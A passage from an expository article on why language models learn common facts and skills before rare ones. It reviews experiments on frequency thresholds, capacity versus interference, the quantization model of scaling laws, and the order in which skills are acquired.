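| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

With the same number of exposures, the model learned either most of the facts or almost none, depending on how much other text was mixed in with them. At the lowest share, even 3,000 exposures were not enough. In the cross-lingual study described earlier, 1,000 exposures were plenty, but those models were five times larger and each such fact appeared about once every 7 million tokens, whereas each person here appeared about once every 160 million.

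The experiment can't prove that the model would never learn the facts. As the biographies' share fell from 80% to 40%, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion to their rarity. Below 40%, it rose much faster, at least exponentially. In practice, the threshold is the share below which the model would need more training than is feasible.

The jump also appeared in the loss, so it doesn't result merely from marking answers right or wrong. It also occurred in a larger model. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies scored near zero when the biographies made up 30% of the training text and about 80% when they made up 40%.

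If low frequency limits what a model learns, deleting some facts should help it learn the others, because each remaining fact then takes up more of the text. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping biographies at 20% of the text. Accuracy was 0.4% with all 1.28 million people and 39.8% with a random 720,000. These scores evidently count the deleted people as well, so the model trained on 720,000 people learned about 70% of the facts about them. With 800,000 people, only 11% more, accuracy was 1.2%.

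Deleting some people from the training data also helped a model learn facts about real people. The researchers took the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, added paraphrases, and continued training a Pythia model on them mixed with other text. Removing half of the people quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. In a separate test, they kept everyone but added very short entries giving only name, birth date and occupation. This made each fact about three times as frequent without increasing the biographies' share of the text, and the model learned 20 times as many.

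A similar jump occurred when models learned a skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the collection with ordinary web text. As model size or the collection's share of the mix increased, accuracy stayed low and then rose quickly. In a typical run, the model saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems but got 60% of a random sample right, so it must have learned a method.

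The capacity theory assumes separate random facts, but it can be extended to methods. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) points out that a model needs less memory to cover many answers when they all follow from one stored item. For example, a model needs to store a method for finding slopes only once to solve many problems, and every worked example adds to the method's frequency. This is another reason to count demonstrations of a skill instead of the particular numbers in them.

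### How fast does the threshold fall?

Gu and colleagues measured the exponent of 1.152 by dividing 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, making some groups much more common than others, and mixing them into web text at a share of 1%. For each model size, they went through the groups from most to least common and took the frequency of the first group with accuracy below 80% as the threshold. As models grew, the threshold fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales.

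The measured exponent is close to the predicted 1.283, but the runs with equally common biographies suggest a smaller effect of size. After 32 billion tokens of training, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn people who appeared about once every 107 to 128 million tokens. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn people who appeared about once every 360 to 400 million tokens. A model six times larger therefore learned people who were only three to four times rarer, whereas the two exponents give a factor of about eight to ten. Each of these rarer people had appeared fewer than 100 times in the larger model's training, so it might have learned even rarer people with longer training.

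For real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA and its Wikipedia page views. They defined a model's threshold as roughly the lowest number of page views above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the threshold generally fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales as models grew, though the slope differed between families. Most of the 30 models from these families and Llama 3 lay near a single line. That line also predicted the thresholds of OLMo models well, even though they weren't used to fit it.

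This is good evidence that larger models know less popular facts, and a forecast would need a regular relation like this. But like the imitation thresholds for image generators, these thresholds don't show that learning is sudden, because accuracy that rose gradually would also cross 60% at some point. Page views are probably an adequate proxy here, since a 60% threshold is likely to fall among fairly well-known entities.

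### Interference between common and rare tasks

Huang and colleagues began with small networks that learned 32 artificial tasks at once. Each task depended on several features of the input, some stronger than others. A network's width limited how many features it could represent. The researchers proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

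For example, suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05, and the common task's fifth has 0.038. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature. The narrower network could learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else, but in this mixture the common task's more useful features take up all its room.

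Training reaches this result through competition between updates. Imagine a single unit that has to serve two unrelated tasks. Each example of the rare task adjusts the unit slightly in that task's favour, and each example of the common task adjusts it back. If G common examples follow a rare one, the share of the rare adjustment that survives is about

e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each training step. With η = 0.01, 82% survives 10 common examples, 14% survives 100, and almost nothing survives 500. Each rare example then starts nearly from scratch. Chang and colleagues measured slower forgetting than this in real language models, so the single unit is only an illustration.

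A wider network loses less of what it learns about rare tasks for two reasons. It has enough units to use different ones for rare and common tasks. Once it has learned the common tasks well, they also cause smaller updates, because updates come only from the remaining error. A narrow network never learns the common tasks that well, so their updates keep overwriting what it has learned about the rare ones.

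To isolate the effect of forgetting, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then gave all the missed examples in one batch, so its overall frequency stayed the same. With longer gaps, networks retained less of the rare task at the end of training, and this forgetting was far greater in narrow networks. In a separate test without these gaps, training ten times longer, for a million steps, did not help networks learn the tasks they had no room for.

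### Rare tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in artificial tasks at controlled frequencies, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. For these tasks, they gave 100 random words secret values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of the words and had to predict a third word that showed whether the first value was smaller. In modular addition, it had to predict the word whose value was the sum of the two values, wrapping back to 0 after 99.

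Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies and did better on problems outside the training data. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models trained on frequent examples solved new problems. These models at first only memorised the training examples and began solving new problems later, a pattern known as grokking.

Comparing models with the same loss on ordinary text shows what size contributed. When there were 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes with the same ordinary loss had about the same loss on the comparison task, though larger models reached that loss with less data. With one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the comparison task levelled off, one model after another, while that of larger models continued to fall. Size therefore affected how quickly models learned the more frequent task and whether they learned the rarer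 one at all within these runs.

The spacing of examples mattered here too. The researchers gave models either one example in every batch, or the same total in bursts of 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples, with gaps of the same number of batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left models with a higher loss on the task. With bursts of 100, larger models kept more of what they had learned until the next burst.

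For more direct evidence of interference, the researchers measured how closely updates from ordinary text lined up with the direction that would improve the comparison task, in the units most involved in that task. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model (standard deviation 0.09).

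These figures show that ordinary text disturbed the task's units more in the small model, but not that it steadily erased the task. The average was positive, which means that the updates from ordinary text tended to help slightly. The effect of the gaps is stronger evidence of forgetting.

### Telling the explanations apart

We can't tell from the exponent whether capacity or interference is responsible, because both give the same law. In the small networks, the remaining loss is the total utility of the features the network leaves out. If that total falls as 1/N^α, the utility of the last feature the network keeps must fall as 1/N^(1+α), which is the threshold Gu and colleagues derived. The quantization model starts from a similar ranking.

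The experiments with equal exposures don't settle the question either. Raising the share of biographies in the text from 20% to 80% also cut the gap between mentions of each person to a quarter, which left the model less time to forget.

Changing the spacing of examples without changing their frequency is a better test. An ideal model with limited capacity would end up storing the same things however the examples were spaced, so the effect of gaps in the OLMo runs favours interference. Gu and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy with smaller batches, which is weak evidence against interference. Larger batches should reduce forgetting because they leave fewer updates between one exposure and the next, but the evidence is weak because they also give each exposure less influence on the update.

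The two explanations also differ on whether learning a rare fact must make the model worse at something else. It must if the model is full, but if the problem is interference, better training could preserve the fact with little or no harm to the rest. In the deletion experiment, the loss on web text was practically the same whether the model learned 40% of the biographies or 1%. This doesn't rule out a capacity limit, because the facts it learned needed only about 3% of the model's capacity, so the expected effect on web text was probably too small to detect.

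In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether learning new material requires forgetting old material. They trained models further on new material while penalising any change in the models' predictions on text those models had generated. This nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. But a 6-million-parameter model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. So forgetting can result from a lack of capacity or from training that fails to preserve old material, and this kind of rehearsal helps to distinguish the two. The same method could show why a model fails to learn a particular rare fact.

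Other evidence suggests that models often memorise fewer facts than their capacity allows. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) reports that this happens whenever the training data contains more information than the model can hold, and that uneven frequencies make it worse. When the training data was cut to fewer facts with more even frequencies, a 110-million-parameter model memorised 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset. The capacity theory predicts some of this gain, since each remaining fact became more frequent, but the shortfall means that real models don't divide their capacity ideally.

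The training method matters as well. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into parameter updates. Adam has long been the usual choice, while the newer Muon evens out the strength of updates to different stored associations. Both worked well on common facts, but Muon did better on rare ones. This may mean only that Muon learns rare facts faster. If it lowered the frequency at which a fact can be learned, its advantage would have to persist after much longer training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that networks had to be much larger to memorise the same facts when their training settings were less well tuned.

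Both mechanisms probably operate. Capacity limits what a model of a given size can know, and interference can keep it below that limit. Huang and colleagues also regard their explanation as complementary to others. A decisive experiment would take models just below the threshold for a set of facts and change the spacing, the optimizer or the amount of rehearsal, while keeping the facts' frequency fixed. If the models then learned the facts without getting worse at anything else, interference had held them back. If they could learn the facts only by losing other knowledge, even after very long training, they had reached their capacity.

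### From sharp thresholds to smooth curves

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises gradually with the number of relevant documents. This is compatible with a sudden threshold for each fact, because their curve averages over many questions and different facts can have different thresholds. Some facts are easier to learn because their wording is consistent or because the model knows related facts. Average accuracy at a given frequency is the share of facts whose thresholds are below that frequency.

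Suppose one model's thresholds range from 1 to 100,000 documents, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold rise in documents moves another fifth of the facts past their thresholds, adding 20 percentage points of accuracy. Average accuracy therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the document count, even though each fact switches from unknown to known. The table adds a model ten times larger, whose thresholds are all 19 times lower.

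| Documents about the fact | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 46% |
| 100 | 40% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 100% |

The larger model's accuracy is 26 points higher at each frequency until it reaches 100%. A tenfold increase in size raises accuracy as much as a 19-fold increase in frequency, so accuracy is log-linear in model size as well. The gain disappears for facts so common that both models know them, and for facts so rare that they fall below every threshold in both. This could explain why size helped so little with the least popular entities in PopQA, while Kandpal and colleagues saw gains on facts that were rare by their measure.

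Real curves are flatter than this example. For BLOOM-176B, accuracy rose by only ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If sharp thresholds alone produced that slope, going from 0 to 100% accuracy would take ten tenfold increases, so the hardest facts would need ten billion times as many documents as the easiest. Facts are unlikely to differ that much in difficulty.

Counting errors probably account for some of the flatness, because facts with the same document count can have very different numbers of real exposures. Some questions are also easy to guess, and others are hard to answer in the expected form, so their results barely depend on frequency. Models may also learn many individual facts gradually. Chang and colleagues found that the probability of a right answer built up over repeated exposures.

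The spread should be narrower for facts of one kind, and a study of scholarly references supports this. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model's accuracy in reproducing papers' bibliographic details with the papers' citation counts. The model mostly made up details for papers with few citations and recalled them almost word for word for papers with more than 1,248. The transition began at about 90 citations, so it covered a 14-fold range, and accuracy varied considerably within that range. Gu and colleagues likewise expect jumps to be less visible in mixed collections such as Wikipedia, where simple facts and complex theories probably have different thresholds.

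## Can a list of skills ranked by frequency explain scaling laws?

Sharp thresholds for individual facts can average out to a smooth accuracy curve, and something similar may happen with the loss. The average loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet some abilities appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of a very large number of abrupt improvements. Their quantization model makes three assumptions:

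- Knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and a model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. A quantum may be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model, or one trained on more data, gets further down the same list.
- The frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law, as word frequencies do under Zipf's law.

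Frequency here means the share of predictions that a quantum improves, which is narrower than the share of the corpus about a topic. A page can mention Paris and France many times, yet knowing that Paris is the capital of France may not help predict any word on it.

### From the list to the exponents

If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the third assumption gives the k-th one a frequency of

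f_k ∝ 1 / k^(1+α)

The simplest version of the model also assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum at most, and that every quantum lowers the loss on its own predictions by the same amount. A model that has learned the first n quanta then loses out only on predictions that need the others. Its loss above the floor is proportional to the sum of their frequencies:

L − L₀ ∝ f_(n+1) + f_(n+2) + … ∝ 1 / n^α

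The exponent drops from 1+α to α because the sum runs over the whole remaining tail. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which rarer quanta reduce loss more per use. It gave nearly the same power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

To bring in model size, suppose that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so its loss above the floor is proportional to 1/N^α. The α in the list is therefore the loss exponent that researchers measure when they train models of different sizes. The k-th quantum arrives when the model has kC parameters, and k is proportional to a power of 1/f, so

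N_critical ∝ (1/f)^(1/(1+α))

The capacity argument of Gu and colleagues gives the same power of frequency.

For data, suppose that a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of each quantum. A dataset of D examples contains about D × f_k that use the k-th quantum, so a quantum ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. The number of quanta learned then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and

L − L₀ ∝ 1 / D^(α/(1+α))

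The data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent. The same formula applies to training steps if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

In this version, parameters and data separately limit how many quanta a model learns, but in practice larger models also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a formula in which model size and the amount of unique text jointly determine this number, so extra parameters help less when unique text is scarce.

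### Sudden steps in a smooth curve

In this example, α = 0.5, and each quantum needs a million parameters and saves one bit on each prediction that uses it. The table shows when some of the quanta are learned and how each changes the average loss above the floor.

| Quantum | Share of predictions that use it | Model size at which it arrives | Average loss above the floor, before → after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
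| 1st | 38.3% | 1 million | 1.000 → 0.617 |
| 2nd | 13.5% | 2 million | 0.617 → 0.482 |
| 3rd | 7.4% | 3 million | 0.482 → 0.408 |
| 4th | 4.8% | 4 million | 0.408 → 0.360 |
| 10th | 1.2% | 10 million | 0.248 → 0.236 |
| 100th | 0.04% | 100 million | 0.0768 → 0.0764 |

Models acquire the hundredth quantum as suddenly as the first. On the predictions that use it, the loss falls by one bit between 99 and 100 million parameters, but the average loss over all predictions falls by only 0.0004 bits. A plot of the average would show a smooth decline, from 0.236 bits at 10 million parameters to 0.076 at 100 million and 0.024 at a billion. The hundredth quantum needs 1,000 times as much data as the first because it is 1,000 times rarer, but it needs a model only 100 times as large.

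### Multitask sparse parity

To check that neural networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 bits identify the task with a single 1 in that task's position, and the other 100 are random. Each task has its own set of three positions among the random bits, and the right answer depends on whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. A network has to learn the positions from examples, and finding them for one task doesn't reveal them for another. The researchers set α to 0.4, which made the most common task about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

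The researchers trained simple networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The average loss fell roughly as a power law as they increased the width, number of training steps or amount of data. On each task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order from most to least frequent. The results were noisier for network size than for data, and the researchers suggest that a network's random starting values may influence which tasks it learns.

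The predicted exponents were only approximately right. The time to learn a task was proportional to 1/f^0.81 instead of 1/f, so a task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. The loss therefore fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. When the researchers varied α, the exponent for model size was below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

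*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) later used a simplified mathematical model to derive scaling laws for this problem, including their constants. But the dataset's designers built it from separate tasks with power-law frequencies. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but it doesn't show whether natural text has the same structure.

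### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues next measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text from the Pile. Average loss across the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend.

The loss dropped sharply at a particular model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. This is consistent with the quantization model if most predictions depend on many quanta that are learned at different sizes. That makes the theory harder to test, because a gradual curve could come from many hidden steps or from gradual learning. The sharp drops are not conclusive either, because there was only one training run for each size and some of the drops may be noise.

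The researchers then tried to find the quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated the gradient, which shows how training on that token would change each parameter. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model uses the same internal parts to predict them. Because the method takes a lot of compute, they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, and only to tokens that the model gave a probability above about 90%.

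Many of the groups made sense. For example, one contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence. Most groups consisted of a single repeated token, but the model usually predicted that token for a consistent reason.

If the groups are quanta, the loss exponent of 0.083 implies that their sizes should be proportional to rank raised to the power −1.083. The researchers measured a power of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. That estimate of the uncertainty may be too low, since the same method gave about −1.1 on the sparse parity data, where the true value was −1.4.

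The prediction of −1.083 is uncertain because it seems to come from a fit to the total loss, whereas the theory concerns only the loss above its floor. Subtracting a floor gives a larger exponent. Gu and colleagues' α of 0.283 on web text would imply a power of −1.283, which is closer to the measurement, but the clustering is too imprecise to distinguish between the two predictions.

It also does not show the order of learning, because it used one small model and only tokens that the model already predicted well. To test the order, the researchers would have needed to find the groups in larger models and check whether the rarer ones appeared later.

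Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also treated quanta as independent, though some natural skills probably depend on others.

### Why rare tasks can take less time than expected

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that the time it takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. They trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and progress on it became rapid only once the network had finished learning the common task.

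The optimizer explains this. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a task ten times rarer contributes a gradient one-tenth the size and takes about ten times as long to learn. Sign descent, a simple alternative, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Before the network has learned either a common task or a rare one, the common task's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient vanishes and the rare task gets full-sized updates. Adam's behaviour lies between those of gradient descent and sign descent.

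Liu and colleagues describe this as competition for a fixed budget of updates. If u_i is the part of task i that the network still has to learn, the task's share of the budget is

f_i × u_i / (sum of f_j × u_j over all tasks + waste)

Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, with no waste. The rare task starts with 10% of the budget. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common task, it has learned 40% of the rare one. The rare task's share of the budget has then risen to 87%.

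In the extreme case, which the researchers call the domino model, each task is far rarer than the one before it and the network learns them one at a time. Every task then takes equally long to learn, however rare it is. With α = 0.5, learning the first hundred tasks takes 100 times as long as learning the first one, compared with 1,000 times under the original assumption. The exponent for training steps rises from α/(1+α) to α, the same as for model size.

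This helps explain the sparse parity results, which Michaud and colleagues obtained with Adam. For α = 0.4, the domino model predicts a learning time proportional to 1/f^0.71 and a loss exponent of 0.40. Both exponents are closer to the measured values (0.81 and 0.45) than the original predictions were (1 and 0.29). When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different Adam settings, the exponents changed. The best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between the two models' predictions.

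Measurements on large language models don't clearly favour either the quantization model or the domino model. The original fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments gave an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. From that value, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the domino model predicts 0.34. The original fit gave a data exponent of about 0.28, while a later analysis of the same experiments put it at 0.37.

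Language models are unlikely to learn skills in a strict domino sequence, because neighbouring skills on a long list have almost the same frequency. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the domino effect was clear only for steep frequency distributions and the first few skills. Their results therefore cast more doubt on the timing of learning than on its order, since frequent skills are learned first in both models.

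### Difficulty as well as frequency

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revises the timing rule differently. It makes the time needed to learn a quantum proportional to the quantum's difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. A quantum that is half as frequent as another but a third as difficult would be learned first.

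They tested 64 parity tasks of equal complexity at different frequencies. The loss on individual tasks fell abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on a typical task. More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. A correlation of that strength implies that roughly one pair of tasks in five was learned out of frequency order, even though the tasks were equally complex.

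Some progress that looked gradual consisted of steps. When a task combined two separate calculations, the network's loss dropped partway after it learned one, levelled off, and dropped again after it learned the other. Michaud and colleagues proposed the same kind of behaviour for tokens whose prediction improves at several model sizes.

Minniti and colleagues also checked the predicted exponents on artificial tasks for three values of α. The measured size exponents were within 6% of the predictions. The data exponents were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

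Finally, they trained a small language model to write numbers in words, so that "346" becomes "three hundred forty six", and split its training into candidate quanta. Those it learned later tended to be less frequent. However, writing out numbers follows a short, known procedure, and the researchers have not yet tested their method on natural language.

### Predicting the exponent from text

In most of these tests, the researchers either chose α or took it from a loss curve. A stricter test would estimate α from text and then use it to predict the loss. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) makes such a comparison, using published estimates of how quickly new information accumulates as a text gets longer. With these estimates, the quantization model's formulas give exponents of 0.25 for model size and 0.2 for data, higher than the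 values of about 0.076 and 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020.

The match is poor but not decisive, because the text estimates came from corpora of billions of tokens, much smaller than those used to measure loss, and published loss exponents vary widely. The prediction for size is fairly close to the 0.283 in Gu and colleagues' study.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent without a list of skills. In their theory, more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back. Two properties of the text determine how much this helps.

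The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. Its strength falls as 1/n^c, where n is their distance in tokens. A model can learn to use a connection only if it is stronger than the random noise in D tokens of training data, which falls as 1/√D. The furthest distance it can use therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)).

The second is how much the extra context helps. As a reader sees more of the preceding text, the uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as 1/n^h. Combining the two gives

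L − L₀ ∝ 1 / D^(h/2c)

The researchers measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | c (connections weaken) | h (uncertainty falls) | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, a model needs about 3.4 times as much text to double the distance over which it can use context. The predicted exponents agreed with the loss curves of models trained on different amounts of text over most of the range tested. The models' losses with different amounts of context also lined up after rescaling, as the theory predicted.

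This is stronger evidence than the Pythia clusters, because the researchers did not adjust the formula to fit the final loss curves. However, they estimated h from the losses of trained models, so the forecast does not come from word counts alone. The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory doesn't deal with model size.

The two theories could both be true, since learning to use more distant words might consist of many discrete steps. But Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies a different order, in which models learn to use nearby words before distant ones. A model could therefore learn a frequent pattern that spans a page later than a rarer one within a phrase. They also cite experiments in which the loss followed a power law even though the training data, such as random walks on a network, had no explicit power-law structure. Scaling laws therefore don't prove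 that skills have power-law frequencies.

### The same exponent without steps

A power law in the frequencies doesn't prove that learning is discrete either. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it. The model can't store a separate set of predictions for every word, because all words share a representation of limited width N. If word frequency is proportional to rank^−(1+α), the model's error still falls as 1/N^α, the same power law as in the quantization model.

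Here, though, the model learns every word gradually. The share that it captures of what typically follows a word of frequency f is about

f / (f + ν)

where ν is the frequency at which a word is half learned. A word ten times more common than this is 91% learned, and one ten times rarer is 9% learned. As the model widens, ν falls in proportion to 1/N^(1+α). This is the same power as for the threshold frequency in the quantization model, but no word has a sharp threshold.

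The result applies to an idealised model, and only when frequencies fall more steeply than the word frequencies in the two real corpora that Enoch and Dohmatob tested. It still shows that frequency can determine how much a model of a given size knows about each item without producing sudden jumps.

### What a matching exponent leaves open

If a future study measured the frequencies of quanta precisely and found that they matched the loss exponent, that would be good evidence that the loss comes from a long tail of unlearned items. It would still reveal little about when a model learns any particular quantum, because the average loss barely depends on the order in which the model learns individual quanta.

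We can see this by scrambling the list. Suppose α = 0.25 and each quantum is learned at a model size chosen at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale, between a tenth of the predicted size and ten times it. Many rare quanta are then learned before more common ones, but the exponent of the loss curve stays exactly the same, and the loss above the floor is only about 6% higher at every size. Researchers would absorb that difference into the constant A when they fitted the curve.

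Systematic differences in difficulty cause another problem. Minniti and colleagues show that if the k-th quantum takes up a number of parameters proportional to k^δ, the size exponent becomes α/(1+δ). The same measured exponent can then come from different lists:

| Frequency of the k-th quantum | Parameters it needs | Size exponent | A quantum ten times rarer needs a model that is |
|---|---|---|---|
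| ∝ 1/k^1.25 | the same for all | 0.25 | 6.3 times larger |
| ∝ 1/k^1.5 | ∝ k | 0.25 | 22 times larger |

A loss curve can't distinguish these cases. An independent measurement of the frequencies could do so only if it were accurate enough to tell 1.25 from 1.5, and the Pythia clustering wasn't that accurate.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would improve predictions in the training corpus. In the scrambled example, their formula gives the right typical model size for quanta of a given frequency, but a forecast for a single quantum can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

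## What else decides what is learned first?

A model can learn one fact long before another that is equally common. The experiments with OLMo models showed that the strength of a task's signal and the spacing of its exposures explain some of these differences. The order may also depend on what the model has already learned, which languages a fact appears in, how varied its wording is, and how common the competing answers are. Some of these factors may be separate causes, while others may just reflect poor measurements of frequency.

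### Skills built from other skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but a language model that can't turn "run" into "running" is unlikely to turn it into "RUNNING". In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed that models learn simple skills before the composite skills built from them, and that the order is much the same in every model. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

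They tested it with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks included copying a string, capitalising a word, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing short sums. Most composite tasks chained such steps, for example translating "hola" into English and then reversing the letters to give "olleh". They ran the tasks on ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at points up to the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as acquired when a saved copy first scored above 80% on it.

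The models learned copying first, then changes of case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation, and finally a long list of harder and composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 even between Crystal, which was trained on a code-heavy mix, and Amber, which was trained mostly on natural language.

This agreement depends on using the same pass mark for every model. When the researchers instead used half of each model's own best score as the pass mark, the average correlation fell to about 0.53 and the lowest was 0.09. The fixed mark is the better test of a usable skill, because a model whose best score is 10% would otherwise pass at 5%. But the researchers also ranked all the tasks a model never learned joint last, which raises the agreement between models that failed the same tasks.

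The evidence that component tasks are learned first is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task was learned no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it was learned before one of them, and in three before both. All three involved finding a first letter, and differences between the tests may explain the result. The published example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, while the composite examples use single words.

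Composite tasks would also tend to be learned later even if learning their components didn't help. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and its errors are independent. It passes the 80% threshold on both steps but gets only 72% of the composite problems right.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activity reveals which tasks develop together. For each task, they averaged the model's activations just before it gave correct answers, which produced one vector (a list of numbers) per task. They measured the similarity of tasks i and j as

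exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²)

where v_i and v_j are the two vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then estimated a held-out composite task's accuracy at each stage of training from the other tasks' accuracy at that stage, guided by these similarities. Across nine models, the estimates explained 68% to 84% of the variation in the held-out tasks' accuracy during training, with average errors of 7 to 20 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 points, so composite tasks have something in common that their components don't capture.

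This method can't yet forecast when a model will learn a task. The vectors come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task. The estimates also require the other tasks' scores from the same point in training.

The study did not count how often the tasks occur in training text, so frequency could explain much of the shared order. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts have similar frequency rankings in different corpora, and the same may be true of skills. For example, ordinary text contains many repeated strings but very few translated words spelled backwards.

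### Common names for hard concepts

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested frequency directly on 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One language model labelled texts by a criterion. A second model was given some of the labelled texts and wrote a rule to explain the labels. The researchers then checked how well the rule reproduced the first model's labels on new texts.

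They used 14 models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters and scored each model's general capability on 240 simple checks. They defined a criterion's onset as the capability score at which its fitted success curve reached half its maximum.

To estimate frequency, they counted how often each word in a criterion's name, and each pair of adjacent words, appeared in Dolma, a public corpus of mostly web text. They then averaged the logarithms of these counts. If models learn common concepts first, higher counts should go with earlier onsets, giving a negative correlation. Across eight fields, the correlation was +0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.09. It was clearly negative only for press releases (−0.18), and positive for humour and creative writing.

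After allowing for frequency, Spangher and colleagues found practically no difference in onset between criteria that describe compact procedures and those that describe vaguer, more diffuse qualities. Compact criteria made up 67% of the quarter that came earliest for their frequency, and 70% of the whole set. Some individual cases do suggest that models learn compact procedures first. "Modularize longer proofs with explicit lemmas" came much earlier than expected from its count, while "Active voice" came late although its words are very common.

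The researchers counted the name rather than the concept, which they acknowledge is a coarse proxy. The count for "active voice" includes active volcanoes and singers' voices. But counting instances of the concept would make this case even harder to explain by frequency, because most English sentences are in the active voice. A model needs to learn how to tell active from passive sentences and which name goes with which, so the relevant count is probably the number of passages that label or explain examples.

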